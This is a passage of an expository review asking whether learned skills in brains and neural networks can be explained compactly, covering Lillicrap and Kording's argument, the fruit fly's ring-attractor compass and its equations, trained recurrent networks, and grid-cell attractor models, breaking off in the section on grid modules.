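# Can Learned Perception and Navigation Be Explained Briefly? Cases from Brains and Neural Networks

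## What a short explanation of a learned skill would be

Animals recognise faces and find their way home, and artificial neural networks now do comparable things. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. It learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing the rules. Researchers who study brains or networks look for a mechanistic explanation, which describes what each part of the system does and how the parts interact to produce the behaviour. They don't yet know how often such an explanation can also be compact, meaning short enough for a person to write down and follow.

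Image recognition shows the difficulty. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that less than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of numbers. Anyone with a copy can read all of them and rerun every step of the computation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how the network classifies an image as a cat, except by pointing to the numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

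### When every part is visible

Neuroscientists usually attribute their limited understanding of the brain to missing data, since they can record only a tiny fraction of its cells. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) asked what experimenters would do to understand a circuit if they could measure every connection, the activity of every cell and every change that learning brings about, all while the animal behaves. People who built artificial networks already had this kind of access. They knew all the connections, the learning rule and the entire history of training, and could run virtually any experiment they liked. They still did not understand the networks, and they had no agreed standard for what understanding would be.

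Gao and Ganguli borrowed a standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Engineers understand fluids in this sense because they can say a good deal about a flow without solving the full equations. A simulation of a brain down to its ion channels would fail the test if running it were the only way to predict what the animal does. Gao and Ganguli instead wanted a hierarchy of simpler models at different levels of detail, each able to predict some important aspect of behaviour. Moving between levels would then show which biological details matter.

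Feynman's test is a loose standard, though. Gao and Ganguli noted that theorists could already describe how the complexity of the functions a deep network can compute grows with its number of layers. That general result passes the test, but it doesn't explain how a particular network recognizes cats, so it isn't a mechanistic explanation of that skill.

Some also argue that brevity is part of understanding, not just a convenience. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that someone who understands a thing better can generate more information about it from less that they have memorised. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies his account to science done with AI. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) extends the idea to neural networks, arguing that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. On this view, a list of a million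 weights explains little even if every entry is correct.

### Neurons, weights and filters

A neuron in a brain signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its tuning is the way its spike rate depends on something in the world. A neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process what the eyes see, may fire most when a bar at one particular angle appears at one particular spot. The units of an artificial network are much simpler. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the standard form: a unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on has the activity

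r = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

The weights w and the constants b are parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. They start out random. Training measures the network's error on some examples, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

Networks for images mostly use convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every position of an image. A filter of 3 by 3 weights fits into a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels at 98 by 98 positions, so nine weights determine the activity of 9,604 units. If each of those units had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need about 96 million weights. Sharing weights also makes the network respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears.

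A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its current activity depends on both the present input and its activity a moment earlier. This lets it carry information over time, which navigation requires.

For single neurons, the usual standard is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, define it as one filter applied to the stimulus, followed by one fixed nonlinear function. This is much like one unit of an artificial network. They also warn that the numbers in the filter describe how the response depends on the stimulus, not physical properties such as the strength of a synapse. A well-fitting LN model can therefore show what a neuron responds to without explaining how the circuit that feeds into it produces the response.

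Researchers commonly score such models by explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in responses that the model predicts, using stimuli held out from fitting. But a neuron's responses vary even when the stimulus is the same. If 60 per cent of the variation in its responses follows the stimulus and the other 40 per cent is noise that changes from one showing to the next, even a perfect model scores only 0.6. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, point out that models that capture a neuron's tuning perfectly can look poor for this reason.

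The remedy is to show the same stimuli several times, estimate what fraction of the variation is predictable, and divide the raw score by that fraction. The perfect model in the example now scores 1, and a model with a raw score of 0.3 gets 0.5. For correlations, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* divides by the square root of the agreement between recordings from two showings, because both recordings contain noise and the model does not. Noise-corrected scores still need some caution, since Pospisil and Bair found that some correction methods in use make models look substantially better than they are.

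With this correction, researchers can measure how much a simple model misses. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded from mouse V1 and tested their models on 500 images, each shown ten times. A network with four convolutional layers predicted 0.73 of the explainable variance and an LN model predicted 0.31, so the simpler model missed about two thirds of it. These figures are for the neurons that responded reliably, roughly half of the 29,608 recorded.

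Researchers can use two other tools to study the inside of a system. Ablation means removing or silencing a part to see what the system can no longer do. Yang and Wang note that experimenters can do this to artificial networks much as they do to brains, either permanently or briefly. A linear probe is a simple decoder trained to read a quantity, such as the position of a wall, from a network's activity.

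A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains the information but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step. One check is to erase the information the probe reads and see whether performance drops. If it does, the information probably mattered, although the erasure may have damaged something else as well. If it doesn't, the network may still be using a second copy. Ablating a single part has the same problem when another part can take over.

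### Few numbers, few parts, few sentences

A model can be "compact" because it has few parameters, because it has few functional parts, or because a person can describe it in a few sentences. A model that is compact in one of these senses is often compact in the others, but it doesn't have to be.

A program can label photographs of cats and dogs by storing 10,000 labelled examples, each of 100 by 100 grey pixels, and giving any new photograph the label of the stored one it resembles most. That sentence describes the whole program, which consists of a store and a comparison, even though the program contains 100 million numbers. By contrast, a network with only thirty weights might do some small task correctly although nobody can say what any of the weights is for and every unit contributes to everything the network does. The shortest accurate description of that network may be the list of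 its weights.

A system with few parts may still need a long explanation. An engineer can draw a Go program as two boxes, one that proposes moves and one that estimates who is winning. The diagram is correct, but it leaves out how each box works, which is almost everything a Go player would want to know.

The number of sentences an explanation needs depends on the reader. If the nine weights of a filter are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, an engineer can say that it takes a horizontal derivative. Someone else will need to hear that the filter responds where the image gets brighter from left to right, and perhaps why that marks an edge. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. Description length, which counts the bits needed to state a model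 and its errors, is less subjective, but a model that takes few bits to state may still be hard to read.

### What the explanation is about

People also talk past each other because they may be explaining different things: what a system represents, how it computes, or how it acquired the skill. A task that Yang and Wang discuss shows the difference. A monkey feels a vibration, waits a few seconds, feels another vibration, and reports whether the second had the higher frequency. Neuroscientists found neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex whose firing during the wait rises or falls steadily with the first frequency. This shows what the neurons represent, but not what keeps them firing after the vibration stops.

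Researchers then trained a recurrent network on the same task and looked for the states in which its activity stops changing. During the delay, the activity settled into a different steady state for each frequency, and these states lay roughly along a line. Its position on the line stores the frequency. This explains the computation in a couple of sentences, although the network has a great many weights. Training explains why the network has such a line, because wrong comparisons counted as errors and a correct comparison requires a memory that outlasts the delay.

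Explanations by training can be informative without describing the mechanism. Yang and Wang recount a 2014 study in which Yamins and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks with different layouts to categorise images. The better a network did this, the better its activity predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of its system for recognising objects. It seems to follow that the neurons respond as they do at least partly because such responses are good for recognising objects, though the study doesn't explain how the neurons produce them.

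### The argument that trained skills do not compress

Lillicrap and Kording think that, for now, complicated skills can be explained briefly only by describing how they came about. They begin with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. A player can still avoid ever losing by applying just three rules in order of importance. The rules compress the game because each covers many positions.

Go has no known set of rules like this. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, and a piece of knowledge that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. More importantly, Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for playing Go well as heavy-tailed, meaning that whichever few a player has learned, the rest still contain much information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, but Lillicrap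 and Kording think these attempts have largely failed.

This step depends on the heavy tail, not on the enormous number of possible games. In Nim, players take counters from heaps of any size, so the number of possible games is also astronomical, but a winning rule fits into a sentence or two. Lillicrap and Kording state flatly that unbeatable Go needs many rules, so many that nobody can know the number, though they also say, more cautiously, that no compact way of valuing a position is known. They give no proof of the stronger claim. It rests on the size of the game, which Nim shows to be weak evidence, and on people's failure to find a short set of rules.

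They then turn from games to object recognition, noting that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and a fair amount about each. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song describes them as red. These facts don't follow from any principle, so people must learn them one by one, and a network that recognises objects as people do must store a great many such facts in its weights. A system with many different skills should be even harder to compress than one that specialises in Go or images.

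They cite attempts to shrink networks as evidence, for instance by distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. Researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to read. Even for the much simpler task of recognising handwritten characters, nobody had turned a network into a form people can read.

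The recipe for training a network does stay short. The architecture (how the units connect), the objective (the error that training reduces) and the learning rule each fit into a few equations. Someone who knows them can rebuild the system, vary it and predict some effects of the changes, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already does. Lillicrap and Kording expect the recipe for a brain to be short too. The human genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, much of it redundant, which limits how complex the instructions for a brain's anatomy and learning rules can be, while what the brain learns afterwards comes from a world without such a limit. They conclude that neuroscientists should arguably ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

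They anticipate an objection from physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas very well even though nobody can list the state of every atom, so perhaps brains also have a compact middle level of description. They answer that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and may carry effects that go back to the animal's birth.

### How far the argument reaches

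Lillicrap and Kording limit their claim in several ways. They expect good short models where the world is simple, as with the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against the movement of the head so that the image stays still. They allow that someone may find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, good enough to write a recogniser directly in code without training it. They also grant that brains could turn out to be easier to explain than artificial networks, for example if brains divide strongly into modules or behave almost linearly.

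Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that nobody familiar with methods such as removing or visualising units would claim a good understanding of AlexNet (an image classifier), AlphaGo (a Go program) or GPT-2 (a language model). Barez and colleagues list many later developments, including a research programme from 2020 that traces how features inside a network combine into circuits, and methods that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They also say that understanding still lags behind what the models can do. Lillicrap and Kording's assessment of the methods is therefore dated, but their argument about compressibility doesn't depend on which methods are available.

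That argument faces a different objection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that networks generalise, meaning they handle inputs they never met in training. They can do so only to the extent that they have picked up structure in the data, and structure is what makes compression possible. A network that classifies new photographs correctly must therefore contain more than separate facts. The proportion of structure to separate facts, such as facts about balloons, probably differs from skill to skill, and we can find it only by examining the inside of the network.

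Much also depends on what one demands of an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that someone could use to do the task. The sentence about the program with 10,000 photographs doesn't meet that demand, because nobody can sort cats from dogs with the sentence alone. It is still a complete account of how the program operates, with the photographs left as data. Lillicrap and Kording also propose dividing a brain into compact principles and incompressible data, but they draw the line between the recipe for learning and everything that learning produces. The photograph program suggests that the line can sometimes fall inside the trained system, between a short procedure and a long table. If so, a skill that can't be compressed into a few parameters can still have an explanation with few parts and sentences.

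The seven cases that follow are the fly's compass, grid cells, a game-playing agent that plans routes, the retina, single neurons of visual cortex, face cells, and curve detectors in an image classifier. By Lillicrap and Kording's reasoning, the fly's sense of heading should be among the easier to explain briefly, because it tracks a single angle, and recognising faces or photographs should be among the harder.

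*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an explanation to be faithful to the computation, legible to a person, and broad enough to hold beyond the examples researchers used to find it. Judging each case therefore means asking what is short (parameters, parts or sentences), how well the short account predicts responses or behaviour not used to build it, and what it leaves out. An account can predict well without being faithful, and whether good prediction amounts to understanding is also disputed. Omissions are easy to overlook because a score of 70 per cent does not show whether the missing 30 per cent comes from small, scattered errors or from a whole class of stimuli that the account gets wrong.

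## How a fly keeps track of its heading

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a compass in its brain. A patch of activity moves round a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and the patch's position on the ring corresponds to the fly's heading. Landmarks help keep the compass correct. In darkness the fly has to track its heading by adding up its own turns, a process called path integration.

This case has the shortest explanation of the seven. Neurons that respond most to similar headings excite one another and inhibit the rest, so activity gathers into a single bump on a ring of neurons. The bump stays in place while the fly stands still. When the fly turns, one of two other sets of neurons moves the bump around the ring. A single equation with a few parameters describes all of this.

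### The circuit

The ring consists of compass neurons (EPG neurons), which branch in a doughnut-shaped part of the brain called the ellipsoid body. Neighbouring neurons there prefer neighbouring headings. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (Stentiford, Knight and colleagues, 2024) describes how compass neurons excite shift neurons (PEN neurons), which send their output back to the ring about an eighth of a turn further round. One set of shift neurons sends it clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

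Shift neurons also respond to how fast the fly turns. During a turn, one of the two sets of shift neurons becomes more active than the other and excites the compass neurons just ahead of the bump, so the bump moves. When the fly stands still, the two sets are equally active and their effects cancel. Inhibitory neurons suppress activity elsewhere on the ring, which prevents a second bump from forming.

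Theorists call this kind of circuit a ring attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity to which a network returns after a small disturbance. A continuous attractor is a family of such patterns, one for each value of a remembered quantity, and in a ring attractor that quantity is an angle. If noise makes the bump too tall or too wide, the network restores its shape. But if something pushes the bump sideways, it stays in the new place, so the circuit can remember any heading. A similar network with a two-dimensional family of patterns could store a position.

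### An equation for the ring

Ring attractors traditionally have a great many neurons. With only a few, the bump should fit some angles better than others and slide towards them, much as a ball rolls into the nearest dip. The fly's ring has just eight or sixteen groups of compass neurons, depending on how one counts them. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, asked whether so small a ring could still store every angle. Their model is

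τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ) + c.

N is the number of neurons, and j and k label individual ones. Neuron j prefers the heading θⱼ, and the preferred headings are evenly spaced around the circle. Its total input is hⱼ, which changes at the rate dhⱼ/dt. The function φ turns input into a firing rate by leaving positive values unchanged and setting negative ones to zero, so neurons with negative input don't fire. Σₖ sums the contributions from all neurons in the ring.

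The term −hⱼ makes a neuron's input fade when nothing sustains it. The time constant τ sets how fast it fades, and is a tenth of a second in the model. Every neuron also receives the same constant drive c.

The square brackets contain the connection weights. The cosine is 1 for two neurons with the same preferred heading and −1 for two with opposite ones, so J_E sets how much more positive a neuron's connections to its neighbours are than its connections to distant neurons. J_I is a negative number that adds the same inhibition to every connection. Noorman and colleagues call the two "local excitation" and "broad inhibition". The last weight contains v, the fly's angular velocity, and disappears when v is zero. The sine in this weight is positive for neurons on one side of an active neuron and negative for those on the other, so it moves the bump by strengthening one side and weakening the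 other. This term stands in for the two sets of shift neurons, on the assumption that they respond much faster than the ring.

### Six neurons can store any angle

Noorman and colleagues illustrate the model with six neurons, which prefer 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240° and 300°. Here J_E = 4, J_I = −3 and c = 1. Before the division by N, a neuron's weight onto itself is −3 + 4 = 1. Its weight is −1 onto a neuron 60° away, −5 at 120° and −7 onto the opposite neuron. Neighbours therefore inhibit each other in this example, but much less than distant neurons do. The table gives the firing rates when the bump rests at four different angles. The neurons at 180° and 240° are silent at all four angles.

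| Angle of the bump | Neuron at 300° | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 60° | Neuron at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.35 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 30° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The firing pattern in each row sustains itself. In the first row, for instance, the neuron at 60° receives (1 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 − 5 × 0.5)/6 + 1 = 0.5, which is its own firing rate. As the bump turns from 0° to 30°, the firing rate of the neuron at 60° rises by as much as that of the neuron at 300° falls. At 30°, the neuron at 300° stops firing and the one at 120° is about to start. Past 30°, the active neurons are those at 0°, 60° and 120°. Every angle in between also has a self-sustaining pattern.

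This works because J_E has the right value. Suppose something pushes a resting bump slightly to one side. If θⱼ now stands for a neuron's angle from the bump's centre, the push changes the neuron's input in proportion to sin θⱼ, so neurons ahead of the centre gain and those behind it lose. The active neurons pass these changes on through their connections. The part that passes through J_I cancels, because gains and losses are equal. The cosine part reproduces the same pattern of changes, multiplied by (J_E/N) Σ sin²θⱼ, where the sum includes only active neurons. If this factor is below 1, the change fades and the bump slides back. If it is above 1, the change grows and the bump runs away from its starting point. At exactly 1 the bump stays where the push left it, which requires

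J_E = N / Σ sin²θⱼ.

With three active neurons, at −60°, 0° and 60° from the centre, the squared sines ¾, 0 and ¾ add up to 1.5, and 6/1.5 = 4. With two, at −30° and 30°, the sum is 0.5, and 6/0.5 = 12. With four, at −90°, −30°, 30° and 90°, the sum is 2.5, and 6/2.5 = 2.4. Noorman and colleagues found these same three optimal values for six neurons. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 optimal values, so the smallest ring that can store every angle with these weights has four neurons.

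### The price of a small ring

When J_E is between the optimal values, the ring stores only a few angles. If J_E = 3, the factor is 3/4 when three neurons are active and 3/2.4 = 1.25 when four are. The bump therefore moves towards a stable angle when three neurons are active and away from an unstable one when four are. It settles at one of six angles, 60° apart, drifting there at about 24° per second on average, according to Noorman and colleagues' formulas.

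The ring also tracks slow turns poorly. With J_E = 3, the formulas give about 37° per second as the slowest turn it can follow. During a slower turn the bump moves a little and then sticks, so the fly could turn a full circle while its compass heading barely changed. At twice that speed the bump keeps moving, but it moves three times as fast at some angles as at others.

A small ring must therefore have almost exactly the right J_E. The range of values that keeps drift below a given limit widens in proportion to N, so larger rings are easier to tune. When Noorman and colleagues added random noise to perfectly tuned rings, the bump also wandered faster in rings with fewer neurons. The larger optimal values of J_E, which produce narrower bumps, protected better against both mistuning and noise.

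### Evidence from the fly

Skaggs and colleagues in 1995 and Zhang in 1996 proposed rings with shifted connections to explain how rodents keep track of their heading, but nobody had been able to measure the connections between a mammal's heading cells. In 2015 Seelig and Jayaraman imaged the bump in flies. According to *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017), the bump followed a landmark and persisted after the landmark had gone. When the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump settled on one and only occasionally switched to the other. Neurons that only responded to what the fly saw would have shown two bumps for two landmarks and none in the dark.

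In 2017, Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons and inferred local excitation and broad inhibition from the bump's response. These are overall effects of one neuron on another, which may run through intermediate cells. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) describes a direct test of the shift neurons. The experimenters gave some of these cells a receptor for the chemical ATP and puffed ATP onto them, which changed the heading that the compass registered.

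Connectomes, which are wiring diagrams reconstructed from electron microscopy, show the connections between neurons. In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) found the loops between compass and shift neurons that a ring attractor needs. A table of these connections looks disordered until researchers sort the neurons by preferred heading. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* (2025) shows that, after sorting, the table has more synapses between compass neurons with similar preferred headings. The connections between compass and shift neurons follow a similar pattern, but with an offset.

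A connectome doesn't show how excitable each neuron is or how strong each synapse is. Modellers usually adjust these unknowns until the model with the real wiring works, which puts shuffled wirings at a disadvantage when they are tested with the same settings. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared several ways of choosing the settings, including a separate search for each wiring. The compass sustained a bump only with its real layout, whichever method Liu used, but a similar claim about an odour-learning circuit reversed when Liu allowed only settings consistent with other measurements.

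*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) makes the case for the wiring look weaker. Yad and Nabila trained networks with the compass wiring of four flies to remember a heading, adjusting the gain of each neuron or cell type and the connections that carry the heading in and out. Most formed nearly perfect ring attractors, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 time steps. But networks with heavily shuffled wiring also remembered headings well over that time, storing them on a distorted loop of activity patterns that the trained output could still decode. So the real wiring seems to matter for the round ring and its bump, but networks can be trained to remember headings without it.

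Noorman and colleagues tested the main prediction about small rings by imaging ten flies in darkness as they walked on a floating ball with their heads fixed. In a badly tuned ring, the bump should drift towards eight or sixteen favoured angles whenever the fly stops, and its speed during turns should depend on its position. They saw no apparent sign of either, and in many pauses the bump hardly moved. However, most of the measured pauses were short, and some flies tracked their turns much better than others.

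The compass becomes less accurate over longer periods in darkness. In recordings from 15 flies, Yad and Nabila measured how much the gap between bump and heading changed over 40 seconds. The root-mean-square change was about 6.4 radians in darkness, roughly a full turn, compared with 2.3 radians with a bright landmark. In the nine flies that went long enough without turning, they couldn't establish that the bump drifted faster in darkness. The errors may therefore build up mainly during turns. Noorman and colleagues had suggested that some inaccuracies come from misjudging the speed of a turn, in which case the ring itself could still be storing headings well.

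This evidence supports the mechanism more than the particular equation. Noorman and colleagues studied what small rings can do in principle and did not fit the model to individual neurons, so there is no explained variance to compare with the scores of models in other cases. They also say it is unclear whether the fly relies on such fine tuning. The flies' bumps drifted less than the model with noise predicts, perhaps because the neurons' own properties help sustain activity.

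### What the fly learns

The ring seems to be largely built in. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026) reports compass cells of nearly identical shape in six insect species, which would be surprising if each animal had to build the ring from experience. This doesn't show how the connection strengths are set, since a fly could inherit the layout and still tune the strengths during its life.

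The fly has to learn how the scene around it relates to its compass. Visual ring neurons, which each respond to part of the view, inhibit compass neurons all around the ring. Two groups, Kim et al. and Fisher et al., reported in 2019 that experience changes these connections. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025) illustrates an account in which a landmark activates certain ring neurons, whose synapses are weak onto the compass neurons for one heading and strong onto the others. The bump of activity settles where the inhibition is weakest. Plasticity can move this weak spot, so the same landmark can indicate different headings in different places.

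Stentiford and colleagues built a model that learns such a map. It starts with random connections from the visual neurons and makes two full turns while receiving both a visual scene and its turning speed. On a third turn, it tracks its heading from the scene alone. The method also worked with videos of forests and buildings, some with moving leaves and people. The learned connection strengths depend on the surroundings, but the rule for setting them is short. It changes the connections between visual and compass neurons that are active together. Like the earlier program that stores photographs, the model combines a brief procedure with data from the world.

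### Networks that learn to track heading

The fly largely inherits its ring, so we can't use it to determine whether learning also produces compact mechanisms. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks of 100 units to track a heading. The networks' connections started out random. Each network received the starting angle and then only the angular velocity at each moment. Training penalised errors in the output heading and, to a lesser extent, high activity.

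The trained units fell into groups much like those in the fly. Compass units responded mainly to heading. Two sets of shifter units responded to both heading and turning, one set to clockwise turns and the other to anticlockwise turns. Compass units excited other compass units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Each set of shifters excited compass units whose preferred headings were slightly further round in that set's turning direction.

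Cueva and colleagues then removed connections to find out what each group did. When they cut the output of the compass units, the bump disappeared, and it formed again when they restored the connections. When they disconnected the clockwise shifters, a stationary bump began to drift anticlockwise because nothing opposed the anticlockwise shifters. When they disconnected both sets of shifters, the bump stayed still. The network has 9,900 recurrent weights, but an explanation with three functional parts correctly predicts the effect of removing each part.

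The network doesn't match the fly exactly. Its shifters connect to compass units much more broadly than the fly's shift neurons do. They also inhibit the compass units behind the bump, a connection that nobody had observed in flies at the time. The distorted loops that Yad and Nabila found show that a network can learn to remember a heading without forming a regular ring, at least if it doesn't also have to follow turns.

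### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, the shift neurons' term is multiplied by v, so it vanishes when the fly stands still. In the fly, both sets of shift neurons stay active and balance each other. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates which inputs would best update the heading stored in a ring of 25 neurons, and the result resembles this arrangement. A model with separate shift neurons can predict what happens when one side fails, but the equation can't. The bump lags behind the fly's movements by about 200 milliseconds, according to *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*.

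Real wiring is also less regular than the equation, which gives every neuron the same connections, rotated to its own heading. Yad and Nabila found that changing all the weights in their trained networks by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10° and 28°. Networks trained on one fly's wiring failed almost completely on another's. A real fly's compass can't be that fragile, so something must keep it stable. Yad and Nabila cite two preprints that offer part of an answer. In one, Biswas and colleagues turned each of four connectomes into an exact ring attractor by rescaling a few cell types. In the other, Hulse and colleagues argue that uneven connections can contain hidden symmetries that support a ring.

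The single number J_I also leaves out differences between kinds of inhibitory neuron. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the compasses of flies and locusts. Both worked as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition let its compass respond faster to turns, while additional connections made the locust's compass more tolerant of noise.

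Finally, the equation leaves out landmarks. Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, found that the height and width of the bump depend on how conspicuous and familiar a landmark is, and that the connections from the senses keep changing quickly as the fly walks. The bump can also align with the wind, as *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) reports for flies following the edge of an odour plume. Rapid learning lets the compass adapt to new surroundings, but Basnak and colleagues found that it also makes the relation between the bump and the world less stable. A fly whose ring works well can therefore still misjudge its heading because it has just learned the wrong landmark.

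## Grid cells and keeping track of position

A rat exploring a room has to keep track of its position as well as its heading. Neurons in its medial entorhinal cortex, an area that feeds into the hippocampus, seem to help. In 2005, Hafting and colleagues reported that some of these neurons, now called grid cells, each fire when the rat is at any of many spots in a room, and that the spots form a regular triangular pattern. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the rat is at one spot or at any of a few irregularly scattered ones.

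The leading explanation of grid cells extends the fly's ring to two dimensions. A network holds a pattern of activity, and the animal's movements shift the pattern. The explanation is short, and several experiments support it. Researchers have also tried to produce grid cells by training artificial networks on path integration, but they disagree about what the results show.

### Four facts to explain

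*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a list of four facts about grid cells from Dorrell and Whittington's 2026 review of theories about why these cells exist. One is that each cell's firing fields form a hexagonal lattice, in which every field has six neighbours at equal distances.

Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module have lattices of firing fields with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted relative to the others. Together, the shifted lattices cover all the positions between one field and the next.

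An animal also has several modules with different spacings. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* describes how the spacing grows in discrete steps from the top of the entorhinal cortex towards the bottom. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), put the ratio between successive spacings at 1.2 to 1.5.

Conjunctive cells fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* places them in the deep layers of the same cortex.

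### Moving a pattern across a sheet of neurons

Burak and Fiete published the standard attractor model of grid cells in 2009. The model is easiest to picture with the neurons of one module arranged on a flat sheet, although real neurons need not be arranged this way. In a simple version, each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those somewhat further away. Uniform activity across such a sheet can be unstable. A slightly more active patch strengthens itself and suppresses its surroundings, so the activity breaks up into separate bumps.

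Schaeffer and colleagues restate the mathematics for a single row of neurons. A ripple in the activity grows if the connections amplify it faster than it fades. Apart from a constant factor, the amplification is

A(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k²/2).

Here α_E and σ_E are the strength and width of the excitation, and α_I and σ_I are those of the inhibition. The number k measures how tightly packed the ripple is, and its wavelength is 2π/k. When the inhibition is wide and strong enough, the amplification is greatest at

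k² = 2 ln(α_I σ_I³ / α_E σ_E³) / (σ_I² − σ_E²).

If the excitation has strength 3 and width 1, and the inhibition has strength 1 and width 2, the formula gives the greatest amplification at k ≈ 0.81, so bumps form about 7.8 units apart. The amplification there is 1.6, and ripples need a value above 1 to grow. If the inhibition's strength falls below 3/8, amplification is greatest at k = 0 and the activity has no preferred spacing. In two dimensions, ripples in several directions grow together and can settle into a hexagonal array of bumps.

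Conjunctive cells move the array. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its lattice but prefer different directions. A conjunctive cell that prefers east excites grid cells slightly further east on the sheet, and it becomes more active when the animal walks east. While the animal stands still, the effects of the cells preferring different directions cancel. When the animal walks east, the input from the east-preferring cells is strongest, so the whole array shifts. The fly's two sets of shift neurons play the same role for clockwise and anticlockwise turns.

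As the animal walks, one bump after another passes over each neuron, so the neuron fires at evenly spaced places in the room. If the bumps are 8 neurons apart and the array shifts by one neuron for every 5 centimetres walked, the firing fields are 40 centimetres apart. A second network whose array shifts by one neuron for every 7 centimetres has fields 56 centimetres apart, 1.4 times as far.

The model explains the hexagons, the shifted copies and the conjunctive cells with three functional parts (grid cells, conjunctive cells and a velocity signal) and few parameters. A rival explanation, in which grids arise from interference between brain rhythms, does not explain why conjunctive cells exist. The attractor idea is older than the discovery of grid cells. In 1997 Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed that a network could represent a large space by repeating its activity periodically, though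 their version implied square lattices.

### Why an animal needs several modules

A single module's activity repeats at intervals of one grid spacing, so it leaves the animal's position ambiguous. Combining several modules can resolve the ambiguity.

In a simple example, three modules of grid cells have periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions along a corridor with numbered positions. The module with period 3 has three neurons, numbered 0 to 2. Neuron 0 fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and neuron 1 fires at positions 1, 4, 7 and so on. The other modules work the same way, so there are 12 neurons, and one neuron per module is active at any position.

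| Position | Active neuron, period 3 | Active neuron, period 4 | Active neuron, period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 41 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 59 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose three modules of grid cells have periods of 3, 4 and 5 positions, with one neuron for each position in a period. No two of the periods share a common factor, so the combination of active neurons repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 positions. Twelve place cells with one position each would distinguish only 12. A fourth module with period 7 would bring the total to 19 neurons and 420 positions. Real modules are two-dimensional and their spacings are not whole numbers, but the principle is the same. *A Computational Model of Visual Recognition Memory via Grid Cells* notes that several grid scales combined can identify locations in a space much larger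 than the largest scale.

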